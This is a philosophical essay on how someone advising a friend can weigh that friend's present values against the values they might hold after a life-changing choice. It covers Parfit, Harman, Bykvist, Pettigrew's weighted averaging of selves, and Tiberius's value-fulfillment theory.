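The most serious objection to serving present values is that they will be past values by the time the person lives with the result, and people seldom think they owe much to their past desires. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he would later prefer another career. He never came to think poetry less worthwhile, but he thought most people would find it hard to believe that his old ambition gave him a strong reason to write poems once he no longer wanted to. When Adam's child is ten, Adam may be as indifferent to some of what he cares about now. If Charlie considers only Adam's present values, he is helping to plan a life for someone who may no longer share them.

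Parfit also compares future selves to future generations, since neither has a vote or any way to defend itself. He imagines a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. Parfit thinks the boy does something morally wrong, as he would if he imposed the same risk on someone else. He thinks this strengthens the case for stopping people from harming themselves, although he grants that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders are less able to tell what is a mistake.

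This comparison gives a helper a limited reason to speak up for the later person. An early and painful death is bad by both the boy's values and the older man's. If Adam were about to take on a ruinous debt, Charlie could likewise object on behalf of any Adam who might have to repay it. But Charlie can't learn from the smoking case whose ideals should prevail when the present and later Adam disagree about what is worth having. Shemmer also takes a moderate position in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holding that people's future reasons sometimes have authority when they deliberate now.

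### The case for later values

Someone who has lived a life for years seems better placed to judge it than someone who is only considering it. Dworkin's work supports both this rule and the other one. He held that nothing makes a person's life better in itself unless that person endorses it at some level. If Siavash becomes a teacher, he will need to find teaching worthwhile then, and his earlier opinion of it won't make his days any better.

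Later gratitude also looks like good evidence that a choice was right, and people often decide by predicting it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she was deciding whether to go to a movie or work on a paper. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, regardless of mood.

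Harman suggests that this reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to the principle, someone should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later prefer it, that this preference will be reasonable, and that she won't be less informed or a worse judge by then. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. By that principle, if a doctor knew that better evidence would reasonably convince her tomorrow that a patient had measles, she should be convinced today.

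Harman thinks the principle about desires is false. In her clearest counterexample, a fourteen-year-old is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. She can foresee this preference, and it will be entirely reasonable. Even so, she should wait, because her life will go much better if she does. Beliefs are different because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. Loving her child will give the girl a reason, which she doesn't have yet, to be glad she had the baby.

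Harman also rejects the weaker claim that the girl can't go wrong because she will be glad whatever she does. In her view, having the baby now would still be unreasonable. She doesn't think it helps to ask which choice would make a person more glad, either. She imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. But if Mary had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, while if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent. Comparing how glad people would be therefore favors any option that gives them someone to love.

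Parenthood is that kind of option. Judging by surveys of regret, Charlie would probably be right if he predicted that Adam would be glad to have had a child, but he could have made the same prediction about the fourteen-year-old.

Harman thinks later gladness is usually a sign that a choice is good, as it was with her paper. But she says the sign is unreliable when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. She also discusses someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, and who might join the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army would teach them to value toughness and respect, but Harman thinks their future approval of these traits is not a good reason to join.

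Shireen should ask why Siavash would be glad to have become a teacher. If he would be glad because he slept better and saw more of his friends, which he already wants, she can count that in favor of the move. If he would be glad only because he could no longer imagine caring about a bonus, she has learned very little about whether he should make the move.

### Approval that the help itself produces

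Pettigrew's worry about nudges applies to more drastic help too. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) applies Harman's question to people who decide on behalf of others and tell themselves "you'll be glad I did it". She retells a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, he would not have been justified. Howard explains that such a father considers only one of his son's possible futures. A boy with sound legs would probably have grown up glad to have them. She thinks a person's future attitudes can help justify a decision made for them, but only if the helper considers that person's attitudes in all the relevant futures.

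Indoctrination can produce approval in much the same way. A man who has spent ten years in a sect that controls what he reads may be sincerely grateful to the friend who recruited him. Resignation can produce it more gently. If Siavash stays in the city because he thinks it is too late to retrain, he may eventually believe that teaching was a childish idea. Philosophers call it an adaptive preference, or sour grapes, when someone who can't get out of a worse situation comes to think it is the better one.

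But a helper should be slow to make that diagnosis. Harman notes that Elizabeth Barnes rejects it for deaf people who prefer their own lives to a hearing life, and Harman doesn't think these people are making a mistake. Shireen may find it hard to tell from the outside whether Siavash has given up on teaching or decided, on reflection, that he doesn't want it.

### When every future self would be glad, or none would

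Comparing all the futures settles the choice only if the future selves agree. Bykvist imagines a philosopher choosing between a teaching position in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Both options are self-endorsing, meaning that whichever he chooses will change him so that he prefers it to the other. Adam may well be in this position.

An option is self-frustrating if choosing it would change someone so that they prefer the alternative. Bykvist's example is a person wondering whether to marry. If they marry, they will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that theirs falls short, and prefer to be single. If they stay single, their standards will remain easier to meet and they will prefer to be married. A friend can't serve this person's later preferences, because either choice would make them prefer the other. But the friend can warn them that they will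 have regrets either way, so regret won't show that they chose badly.

Bykvist thinks that knowing all the facts would make the future selves agree only for some people. Someone who wants to be married only as long as they would still like it will lose interest on learning that they wouldn't, but someone who thinks marriage is sacred has no such condition. More generally, what well-informed people want still depends on their characters, and a choice like this can change a person's character.

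In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist proposes that what matters is how a person would feel about a life while actually leading it. What they would think of a life they never led is irrelevant. He represents attitudes by numbers, positive for liking a life, negative for disliking it and zero for indifference. His figures for a choice in which both options are self-frustrating can be applied to marriage like this:

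| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| If the person marries | -2 | 0 |
| If the person stays single | 8 | 6 |

In each row, the person prefers the life they didn't choose. Bykvist's proposal excludes the 0 and the 8 because they are attitudes to a life the person isn't leading. That leaves -2 for marriage and 6 for staying single, so staying single is better, even though the single person will go on wishing they were married. The proposal can settle a choice between two self-endorsing options in the same way, if the person would love one life and merely put up with the other.

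Choosing the life Siavash would like while living it can also go against a preference that both of his future selves share. Suppose that if he stayed in the city, he would be indifferent to his own life (0) and dislike the idea of teaching (-2). If he taught, he would like his life (6) but like the idea of the city even more (8). He prefers the city in both cases, yet he likes the life he has only if he teaches. Bykvist uses these numbers to show that two natural principles can contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for someone if they favor it while living it. The second is that a life is better for someone if they would prefer it whichever life they led. Bykvist concludes that preferences between two lives don't determine which is better. So if Shireen decides to serve Siavash's later values, she still has to choose whether to go by how he would rank the two lives or by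 how much he would like the one he led.

Liking one's own life is the more plausible measure, but it is hard to use when someone would like both lives. Shireen would then have to compare how much two possible versions of Siavash like their lives, and Bykvist acknowledges that such comparisons are controversial. The measure may also reward low standards. In the marriage example, the single person scores higher partly because they are easier to please.

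Harman's story of Mary is less of a problem for Bykvist than it seems, because Mary could be intensely glad that her fifth child exists and still like her life as a whole less than she would have with four children. Harman's example of a drug is harder for him. The drug would lead someone to make terrible choices and keep them happy with those choices as they made them, so they would give their life a high score. Bykvist sets cases like this aside by assuming that the attitudes he counts are rational, autonomous and authentic. A helper can't assume that, and has to consider how the person came to have their attitudes.

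### How the change came about

If Shireen would give less weight to Siavash's love of teaching because he had merely picked it up from his colleagues, she would give it even less if a recruiter had lied to him about what the job achieves. It is hard to turn such judgments into a general test.

Franklin-Hall proposes a test for people with dementia that could be used more widely. One of his examples is Mr. Amato, who lives in a care facility and walks around half-undressed. He doesn't seem to mind, but he used to consider privacy and propriety essential to living with dignity. Franklin-Hall asks whether Mr. Amato can still understand what he used to value and why. If he can, and no longer cares about privacy and propriety, he has revised his values, and the old ones no longer bear on what is good for him. If he can't, he has merely lost those values, and they still have some bearing on what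 is good for him because they were his last authentic view of it.

By this standard, the Russian nobleman's change of mind counts, since he is mentally competent and can presumably remember why he was a socialist. But Franklin-Hall requires only that a person be able to reflect on the old value, so the change would count even if he had never thought the matter over and had simply picked up his neighbors' opinions. That requirement may be enough for cases of dementia, but it does little to rule out the effects of social pressure on healthy adults.

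A stricter test would accept new values only if the person had reached them by reflection. It would rule out too much, because people don't reason their way into loving a newborn. According to Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, new values typically follow a change in something deeper, such as personality. People don't usually reason their way into these values either. Under this test, Charlie would have to disregard almost everything Adam would come to care about as a father.

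But if love is an acceptable cause, a helper needs a way to distinguish Adam's devotion to his child from a follower's devotion to a sect leader. The obvious answer is that only the child is worth loving. That answer relies on objective goods, things that are good for people whatever they value, and a helper who wants to go by Adam's own values would prefer not to rely on them.

One alternative is to ask whether the new value would survive if the person knew how they had acquired it. The follower might lose his devotion if he found out where his donations went. Adam would still love his child even if he learned how hormones and sleepless nights had produced that love. This test excludes values that depend on deception, without ranking any way of life above another. It doesn't exclude the old clown's gratitude, since he knew what his father had done. To exclude that, the test must also take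 into account the use of force and the fact that he was too young to consent. It then relies on a moral view about how people may treat children, but still doesn't require a view about whether a clown's life is good.

Another possibility is to let people decide beforehand which ways of changing they accept. Adam might welcome being changed by love for a child but not by pressure from his parents. But this makes present values decisive again. The nobleman could dismiss any future conservatism as corruption, however carefully he later thought it through. The man in Ullmann-Margalit's story who dreaded becoming boring could have ruled out the change that made him happy.

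Harman avoids these difficulties because she is willing to say which life would be better. Almost everyone will agree with her about the fourteen-year-old, but perhaps not about her example of parents deciding whether to get cochlear implants for their deaf baby. Harman thinks a hearing life would be better and the parents should choose the implants. Howard doubts there is enough reason to believe this about a particular child. Appeals to objective goods are therefore most convincing in cases where a helper hardly needs them, and Adam's choice is not one of those cases.

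Without such an appeal, Charlie can still discount values that Adam would acquire through deception or force, or by losing the ability to think about what he used to care about. But Adam could become either a devoted father or a contented childless man without any of these things happening. In that case, Charlie can't choose between the two lives by asking how Adam's values would change. He would have to judge one life better or find a way to give weight to both sets of values.

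## Giving weight to both sets of values

Shireen can give weight to the values of both the Siavash she knows and the teacher he may become. Friends going on holiday together usually look for a plan that gives each of them something, and a person can do the same for the different stages of their life. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops this idea in detail. It describes a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, in which the present self makes decisions on behalf of the whole group.

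### The weighted average

Pettigrew's method gives each possible future a score. Every self who exists in that future rates it as a whole, and each rating counts in proportion to the weight that the person gives to that self:

score of a future = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first self's rating, w₁ is the weight on that self, and the weights add up to 1. If an option could lead to several futures, the person uses the expected value of those futures' scores. A future's score includes only the ratings of selves who would exist in it. If Siavash stays in the city, he never becomes a teacher, so that future's score doesn't include a rating from his teacher self.

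Suppose Siavash now rates staying at 7 and teaching at 4. If he stays, he will later rate staying at 8. If he teaches, he will later rate teaching at 9. If we ignore his past selves and give his present self a weight of w and his later self a weight of 1 − w, staying scores 7w + 8(1 − w) and teaching scores 4w + 9(1 − w).

| Weight on present self (w) | Staying | Teaching | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
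| 0 | 8 | 9 | Teaching |
| 0.25 | 7.75 | 7.75 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Staying |
| 0.75 | 7.25 | 5.25 | Staying |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Staying |

The top row counts only Siavash's later values, and the bottom row counts only his present ones. Teaching wins only if the weight on his present values, w, is below 0.25. With equal weights, staying wins because Siavash would be only slightly happier with his life as a teacher than if he stayed, while he now thinks much less of teaching than of staying.

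Equal weights can also favor the option that changes someone's values. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri has offers to train as a police officer or to work as a conservation officer. She values following rules a little more than directing herself, and police work would make her value following rules much more. She rates police work at 3 now but would rate it at 10 once she was used to it, and she rates conservation at 5 throughout. Police work has the higher weighted rating as long as the weight on her present self is below 5/7, so with equal weights she should join the police.

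### Why average at all

Pettigrew argues for counting other selves by contrasting beliefs with values. Someone who decides for a group can rely on her own beliefs about the facts, because everyone in the group wants those beliefs to be accurate and she has done her best to make them so. But if she relied only on her own values, the other members could fairly complain. Siavash is in the same position when he decides for his later selves. He can use his present estimate of how likely he is to enjoy teaching, but he shouldn't use only his present view of what makes a job worth having.

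That is a reason to compromise between the selves, and there are many ways to do it. Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from a principle of "minimal mutilation": roughly, that a compromise should depart as little as possible from what the parties think. Suppose Siavash now rates staying at 7 and teaching at 4, but would rate them at 2 and 9 if he became a teacher. A cautious compromise might take the lower rating for each option, giving 2 and 4. On a graph with one axis for each option, that point is 5 units from each self's view. The plain average, 4.5 and 6.5, is only about 3.5 units from each, so both selves have reason to prefer it. In general, for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self.

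This is a good argument against other compromises, but it won't persuade someone who thinks compromise is the wrong aim. Parfit's young man, who thinks a life devoted to status is contemptible, would say that averaging treats his ideal as a mere taste. Pettigrew partly answers this objection by saying that people may give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. The Russian nobleman could perhaps use this exception to ignore his conservative later self, but Siavash can't if he merely expects to find his later self a bit earnest.

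Averaging also has a technical weakness that affects how a helper should ask questions. Pettigrew (2017), in an earlier draft of the book, illustrates it with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to go to the cinema to see *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at -5, and she is 75 percent sure it is the biography. Noni's ratings are the other way round, and she is 75 percent sure it is the drama. Each therefore gives the outing an expected rating of 1, which is higher than the 0 they give staying at home. But if they average their ratings for each film, both films score -1, and they should stay at home.

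The same thing can happen within one life, because present and later selves may have different beliefs about what an option involves. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe each future in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves would ever care about, and only then to average. Nobody can do this completely, but Shireen can ask Siavash to rate a particular school, with its hours, salary and commute, rather than "teaching", which he may picture as a quiet village school.

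### What the present self owes to past ones

Most people doubt that abandoned desires count for anything, as Parfit did about his boyhood wish to be a poet. Pettigrew agrees that they often don't, but makes an exception for past selves who made sacrifices. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to help educate her. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but nobody would think it odd if she decided to go because she knew her grandmother had wanted her to. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with friends to practice and to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and took up particle physics. She could get a university place only because of the work her earlier selves did, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what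 they wanted.

He goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by their past selves have an obligation to give those selves' preferences some weight. He calls this the Beneficiary Principle.

An obvious objection is that Roshni's grandmother never stopped valuing education, whereas Blandine stopped valuing music. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values until it was replaced. The reply works only if selves are separate enough to be owed something. Someone who thinks one continuing Blandine made the sacrifices and then changed her mind can say she has released herself from any obligation, much as the nobleman tried to release his wife from her promise.

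If the principle is right, it can change which option comes out ahead for Siavash. Suppose he can afford to teach only because he worked very long hours in his twenties, when he wanted a career in finance more than anything else. That younger self would have rated staying at 9 and teaching at 2. With a weight of 0.2 on his present self and 0.8 on his later self, teaching wins by 8.0 to 7.8. If he moves just 0.1 of the weight from his later self to his younger self, staying wins by 7.9 to 7.3. The savings that make teaching possible would then also count against it, which seems strange. Shireen might mention what his younger self worked for, but she would be unwise to insist that he owes it to that self to stay.

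We also don't need past values to explain why people should resist a lapse. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who feels drawn to call for a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his atheist values and that fear is interfering with them, so his present values already give him a reason not to call. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, another atheist, who converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on her way home. When she asks for a priest, she is acting on her real values, even though they are new.

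### Measuring two selves on one scale

These calculations all assume that a 9 from the teacher means the same as a 9 from the present Siavash. If the teacher's scale is too narrow, the result can change. At equal weights, staying scores 7.5 and teaching scores 6.5. Raising the teacher's ratings by about 22 percent turns his 9 into an 11 and produces a tie, and any larger increase makes teaching the better option. Giving the present self more weight makes the result less sensitive to the teacher's scale. At w = 0.75, a tie would require an increase of about 89 percent.

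Economists have a standard way of measuring how strongly one person values things at one time. They take the best and worst outcomes the person can think of and ask what chance of getting the best, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good as getting some third outcome for certain. If the person needs an 80 percent chance, the third outcome is 80 percent of the way up their scale. But the numbers at the top and bottom of the scale are arbitrary, so 0 to 10 is as correct as 0 to 100. If we measured Siavash now and again in ten years, we couldn't compare the two sets of numbers, just as we can't compare two temperatures without knowing whether each is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising this problem for one person's selves at different times, though economists already knew it as a problem about comparing different people.

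The zero point matters as well as the size of the units. If the same two people rated every option, adding 2 to all of one person's ratings would raise every option equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But the teacher exists only if Siavash teaches, so adding 2 to all the teacher's ratings raises the score for teaching and not the score for staying. At equal weights, that is enough to make the two options tie.

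Pettigrew considers several ways of lining up the two scales and rejects most of them:

- **Imagining both positions.** The economist John Harsanyi suggested that one person could compare being Ben in one situation with being Camille in another. Siavash would have to judge whether losing his job now would be better or worse than being a teacher whose pupils fail. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this when the later self is very different, and Paul holds that they can't.
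- **Matching the best and worst outcomes.** Every self could give 0 to the worst thing it can imagine and 1 to the best. But then someone who dreams up a more horrible torture automatically rates lemon ice cream more highly than before, because it is now further from the bottom.
- **Finding something whose value hasn't changed.** Aneri may say that she likes chocolate ice cream exactly as much as she did before she joined the police. But she is now comparing lives in which she eats chocolate ice cream as a police officer, and she values all of those more than she used to. At most, the difference between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same, which fixes the size of the units but not the zero.

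In his own solution, people compare a change in their opinion of one outcome over time with the difference they saw between two outcomes at one time. Suppose that Siavash, while still in the city, rates staying at 7, teaching at 4 and a dull office job at 2. Later, as a teacher, he judges that his opinion of teaching has risen by as much as the gap he used to see between staying and the office job. That gap was 5, so he now rates teaching at 9 on the old scale. One more comparison of this kind, for a different outcome, fixes both the zero and the unit size of his new scale relative to the old one.

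People do seem able to make rough comparisons like this. A new father may say that his care for family life has grown by as much as he once preferred his job to unemployment. But the person best placed to compare has already made the choice and changed. Siavash can only predict what he would say, and Shireen can only ask people who have made a similar move, whose memories of what they used to value may be unreliable.

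In a reply to Paul that Villiger reports, Yoaav Isaacs argues that only current preferences count, so nobody has to compare two selves' scales. But the teacher's values then have no weight of their own, and matter only if Siavash already cares about them.

Because the scale is so uncertain, Shireen shouldn't treat a small difference in scores as an answer. She could check how wrong the numbers would have to be to change the result. If teaching still scored lower after she doubled the later rating, she could stop worrying about the scale. If a change of 22 percent reversed the result, she could tell Siavash that the method doesn't settle his choice.

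### What could fix the weights

Equal concern for every time in a life seems like the fairest way to set the weights, and it can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose Siavash has held his present values for 15 years and would spend the next 30 with a teacher's values. If every future year counts equally and the past doesn't count, almost all the weight goes to the teacher's values, and teaching scores higher. If past years count too, and his past selves agree with his present one, his old values get a third of the weight, and staying scores about 7.7 to teaching's 7.3. If each set of values counts once, however long it lasts, the weights are equal and staying leads by more. Each of these is a form of equal concern, and choosing between them requires a view about what a self is and whether the past matters.

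A second approach gives more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one through shared memories, character and values. Pettigrew thinks people are permitted to do this, just as they may favor friends and family over strangers. It fits how people talk, since Siavash might say he can't see himself in the teacher. But the later Siavash who stays in the city would probably be much more familiar to him. If he still weights his present and later selves equally for staying, but gives the teacher a weight of only 0.2, staying still scores 7.5 while teaching falls from 6.5 to 5. Teaching then scores lower because it would change him, as well as because he has a low opinion of it now.

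In an earlier paper, *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew worried that such weights could make people chauvinistic about their current values. He thought something would have gone wrong if he decided against adopting a child because his later self as a parent was too unlike him to count for much. He also noted that asking which values a person would like to have doesn't help, since the answer can change too.

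The philosopher Susanne Burri raises a related objection in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. He is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self, so giving weight to connection favors the promise. Burri then invents Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because its values are morally better.

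Pettigrew's theory allows that too, and this is Burri's main complaint. Almost any decision can be the best one under some choice of weights, so the theory gives someone who is stuck little practical guidance. She recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better. Her complaint seems right in Siavash's case, since he could reach either answer without breaking the method's rules. But he would have learned that the answer depends on whether his present self gets more than a quarter of the weight, and he and Shireen could at least talk about that.

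The remaining possibility is to let the person choosing set the weights, within limits. Pettigrew thinks people have a duty to give every self some weight unless its values are abhorrent, and may have a duty to give extra weight to the selves the decision will affect most. Beyond that, they have "wiggle room", as he puts it in a 2021 Open for Debate post with the same title as the book. He compares this to politics, where someone can rationally vote against their own narrow interests because of the weight they give to other people.

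The present self has this discretion, even though the teacher would presumably give more weight to himself. Pettigrew replies that someone deciding for a group has to consider what the others value, but not how they would divide the weights if they were in charge. This avoids an endless regress of averaging the weights, then the weights on those weights. It also gives the present Siavash back much of the authority that averaging seemed to take away.

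### Whether a helper may use different weights

If the weights are up to Siavash, Shireen can't choose the ones that produce the answer she likes. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) examines how far others may rely on their own weights, using the case of a government that steers its citizens' choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would, when well informed and thinking clearly, judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that the nudge itself can produce that judgment.

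Pettigrew gives a counterexample to repairing the test by asking people both before and after the nudge. A childless person rates parenthood at 128 and staying childless at 120. If they adopt, they will rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They would prefer parenthood at both times, so nudging them into it passes the repaired test, even though it would make them think much less of their life.

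Pettigrew therefore keeps the two questions but has people answer them using their weighted averages. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 99 and childlessness 120, so the nudge fails the test. In another case, someone rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12. The nudge passes if, after adopting, the person also puts more weight on their new self than on their old one.

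Many people will find that second verdict hard to accept. The person would rather not have a child, and Pettigrew begins by saying that nudging them into it seems wrong. He would have to argue that someone who really gives a quarter of the weight to their later self already has good reason to adopt, all things considered, whatever they feel at the moment. That argument relies heavily on the later rating of 128. Any later rating above 24 would give the same verdict, and as Harman's examples show, loving a child can produce intense approval even when having the child was a mistake. If Charlie reasoned this way about Adam, he could justify pushing him toward fatherhood almost whenever he expected Adam to love the child.

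The first verdict would also change, in favor of parenthood, if the person in the unhappy case gave their present self more than about 93 percent of the weight. So ignoring a later self who seems alien can lead someone to choose a life that self will dislike, as well as to reject one it would love.

To use this test, a helper needs to know the other person's weights, and people rarely talk about them. Pettigrew suggests looking at what the person says, how they have chosen before, and how similar people choose. If Siavash says he doesn't recognize himself in the teacher, he probably gives that self little weight. Shireen could also ask how he feels about sacrifices he has made for the future, such as paying into a pension.

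Often the person has never settled on how to weigh the two sets of values. Pettigrew thinks a government may then nudge them only if it has strong evidence that, on reflection, they would set their weights in a way that favored the nudge both before and after it. He objects to nudges that go beyond this because he thinks governments shouldn't have the power to shape what their citizens want. He doesn't think such nudges necessarily violate autonomy, since people may endorse the values they acquire. Shireen has nothing like a government's power, so his objection is weaker in her case. But she also has less excuse for guessing, because she can ask Siavash to think about the weights before she tries to influence him.

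Siavash and Shireen may still disagree, for example if Siavash gives the teacher a weight of 0.05 and Shireen thinks that is irrational. Pettigrew allows a nudge if Siavash holds his view only because someone misinformed him about the arguments, and would drop it if he heard them. If Siavash knows the arguments and isn't persuaded, Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always go by Siavash's idea of rationality. Pettigrew applies this even when neglecting a later self looks selfish, because governments don't normally nudge people to be faithful to their partners or honest with their friends either.

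A friend can say things that a government shouldn't. Shireen can tell Siavash that 0.05 seems very little for someone who may spend 30 years in a classroom, and he can change the figure if she convinces him. But on Pettigrew's view, she can't work out the answer with her own weights, steer him toward it without telling him, and then claim to have followed his values.

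## Value-fulfillment theory and its advice to helpers

Pettigrew's averaging accepts most of a person's ratings as given. If Siavash rates his city job at 7, the 7 goes into the sum, even if what he likes about the job is ruining his health. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius thinks a helper should look at the values behind such ratings, because some may be bad for the person who holds them. Her value-fulfillment theory is about well-being, meaning what makes a life good for the person living it, whether or not it is morally admirable. Tiberius outlined the theory in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* (2014), and her book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) applies it mainly to friendship.

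Desire theories equate well-being with getting what one ultimately wants, so they have trouble explaining why it would be bad for someone with anorexia to become as thin as she wants to be. Objective-list theories name goods such as friendship and knowledge, and may count something as good for a person who has no interest in it. Tiberius places her theory between the two, holding that what is good for people depends on their own values but that they can be wrong about which values to have.

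According to value-fulfillment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she pursues and fulfills values that suit her emotions, that she can realize together, and that seem to her to make her life go well. Her best life is the one with the most value fulfillment overall, given her personality and surroundings.

### What it is to value something

People who value something want it, have feelings about it and judge that it matters to how their lives are going. These attitudes are fairly stable. Tiberius's example is a woman who values being a parent. She makes plans that include time with her child, is disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she thinks about how her life is going.

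A person's desires, feelings and judgments about what matters can conflict. Tiberius, in *A philosophical approach can help you identify what truly matters*, describes someone who values being a high school teacher because science education seems extremely important, but who is incurably impatient and angry with the kids. Siavash could turn out like this, and Shireen wouldn't find out by asking what he values, because he would sincerely say "teaching". Tiberius suggests paying attention to boredom, headaches and insomnia, and to activities in which people lose themselves. She adds that friends often notice what the person has missed. If Siavash sits in at a school for a week, Shireen may learn more from his mood in the evenings than from his opinion of the profession.

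### Succeeding by a value's standards

Every value comes with standards for success, and people who share a value may have different standards for it. Tiberius gives the example of music in the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*. One person may think valuing music requires playing an instrument at a high level, while another may think it requires appreciating other people's performances.

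Whether someone meets a standard is usually a matter of fact. A father who believes he is close to his daughter may be wrong, and so be failing at something he values without knowing it. Tiberius defines value fulfillment as succeeding by the standards of one's values while still thinking that these standards matter, so success alone isn't enough. If Siavash's firm promotes him after he has stopped caring about his career, the promotion does little for his well-being, except through other things he values, such as the money.

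That is one reason to measure well-being over time. Another is that values compete, so doing very well by one for a while can mean doing much worse by others. Tiberius imagines Bob, who mainly values meaningful work and family life and never has enough time for both. If both really matter to him, he may get more fulfillment in total from moderate success at each than from dropping one to excel at the other. He probably wouldn't excel anyway, since working all the time often doesn't lead to progress, and his health and enjoyment would suffer.

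Tiberius also uses the long view to explain self-sacrifice. According to a review of the 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she describes Dahlia, who devotes all her time and resources to fighting climate change. Dahlia is doing what she values most now, so it is hard to see how a theory based on her values could count this as a sacrifice. Tiberius answers that Dahlia is giving up long-term fulfillment. The reviewer isn't convinced, because Tiberius also says that taking a long-term view "does not mean 'the longer the better'". If Dahlia couldn't live with herself otherwise, her campaign may be part of the most fulfilling life open to her. So a friend who wants to tell Dahlia that she is harming herself needs better evidence than the number of things she has given up.

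### Which values are appropriate

Tiberius calls the values that count toward well-being *appropriate values*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book describes these as values that suit a person's desires and emotions, that the person approves of on reflection, and that are "capable of being fulfilled together over time". In *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, Fabian (2022) uses psychological research about the self to explain how people identify and refine such values.

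A helper who criticizes someone's values on this basis has to start from other things the person cares about. Tiberius points out that for someone with anorexia, the value of being thin competes with physical and mental health, and even with staying alive, which she needs to do to fulfill any value at all. An obsession with money can likewise crowd out most of what a person cares about. So Shireen could call Siavash's expensive tastes inappropriate if they kept him in a job that left no time for the friends he cares about more than restaurants, but not merely because she finds them shallow.

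Limiting criticism in this way has a drawback. Philosophers sometimes imagine a person who wants only to count blades of grass, and many find it hard to believe that such a life could go well. On Tiberius's theory it could, under certain conditions, although the person's other needs and feelings would often give reason to doubt that it does. She also accepts that some immoral people may do well for themselves, which she calls "an unfortunate fact about human life".

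The reviewer finds it unclear why values have to suit a person's emotions. Feelings might matter only because people find it easier to succeed at what they enjoy. In that case, a strong-willed ascetic who does what he thinks right, against all his inclinations, could have a life that is going well. Or feelings might be the basis of what people value, in which case something is wrong with his life however much he achieves. Siavash would be in the same position if he taught well out of conviction and disliked every day of it.

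A more recent statement of the theory seems to settle this case. *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (University of Kansas, 2026) reports on a chapter by Tiberius and the philosopher Jason Raibley, who hold that it is directly good for people to care about things in an unconflicted way, with motives, judgments and feelings aligned, and that it is also good for them to realize their values through their own agency. On this account, if Siavash taught well but unhappily, he would lack something good in itself as well as useful. But the account appears to make inner harmony good for people whether or not they value it, which moves it a little closer to objective-list theories.

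### Core values and the forms they take

Tiberius calls a value core to the extent that it is important to the person, central to their other values, or likely to be something they value at least partly for its own sake. Health, friendship, family and meaningful work are core values for most people. These values are too general to pursue as they stand, so a person needs what Tiberius calls a specification, a particular form that the value takes in their life.

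A specification of a value differs from a means to it. Someone who runs marathons as a means to fitness would lose nothing by switching to swimming if it worked as well. Playing the piano is a specification of valuing music, so a person who plays is already doing what they care about. The same core value can also take different forms in different people's lives, or at different stages of one life. In *What Do You Want Out of Life?*, Tiberius says that people can fulfill the value of family by staying at home with children, providing money or doing some of each, and that fun may mean snowboarding at thirty-five and ballroom dancing at sixty-five.

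Shireen can use this to ask more precise questions. If Siavash says he wants a successful career, she could ask whether he means his title, his salary, the chance to use his skills or a contribution to something worthwhile. If he mostly means the contribution, then finance and teaching are two specifications of a value he already has, and moving between them would change him less than it seems. If he means the salary, teaching would greatly disappoint him unless he adopted a new core value.

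Tiberius denies that each person has a single best life, because general values can take many forms and the same values can fit together successfully in several ways. The units of fulfillment are also too large for anyone to rank lives by tiny gains and losses. On this view, each person has a set of lives that would be roughly equally good for them. The weighted average, by contrast, can favor staying over teaching by 7.7 to 7.3, a difference Tiberius would presumably regard as false precision.

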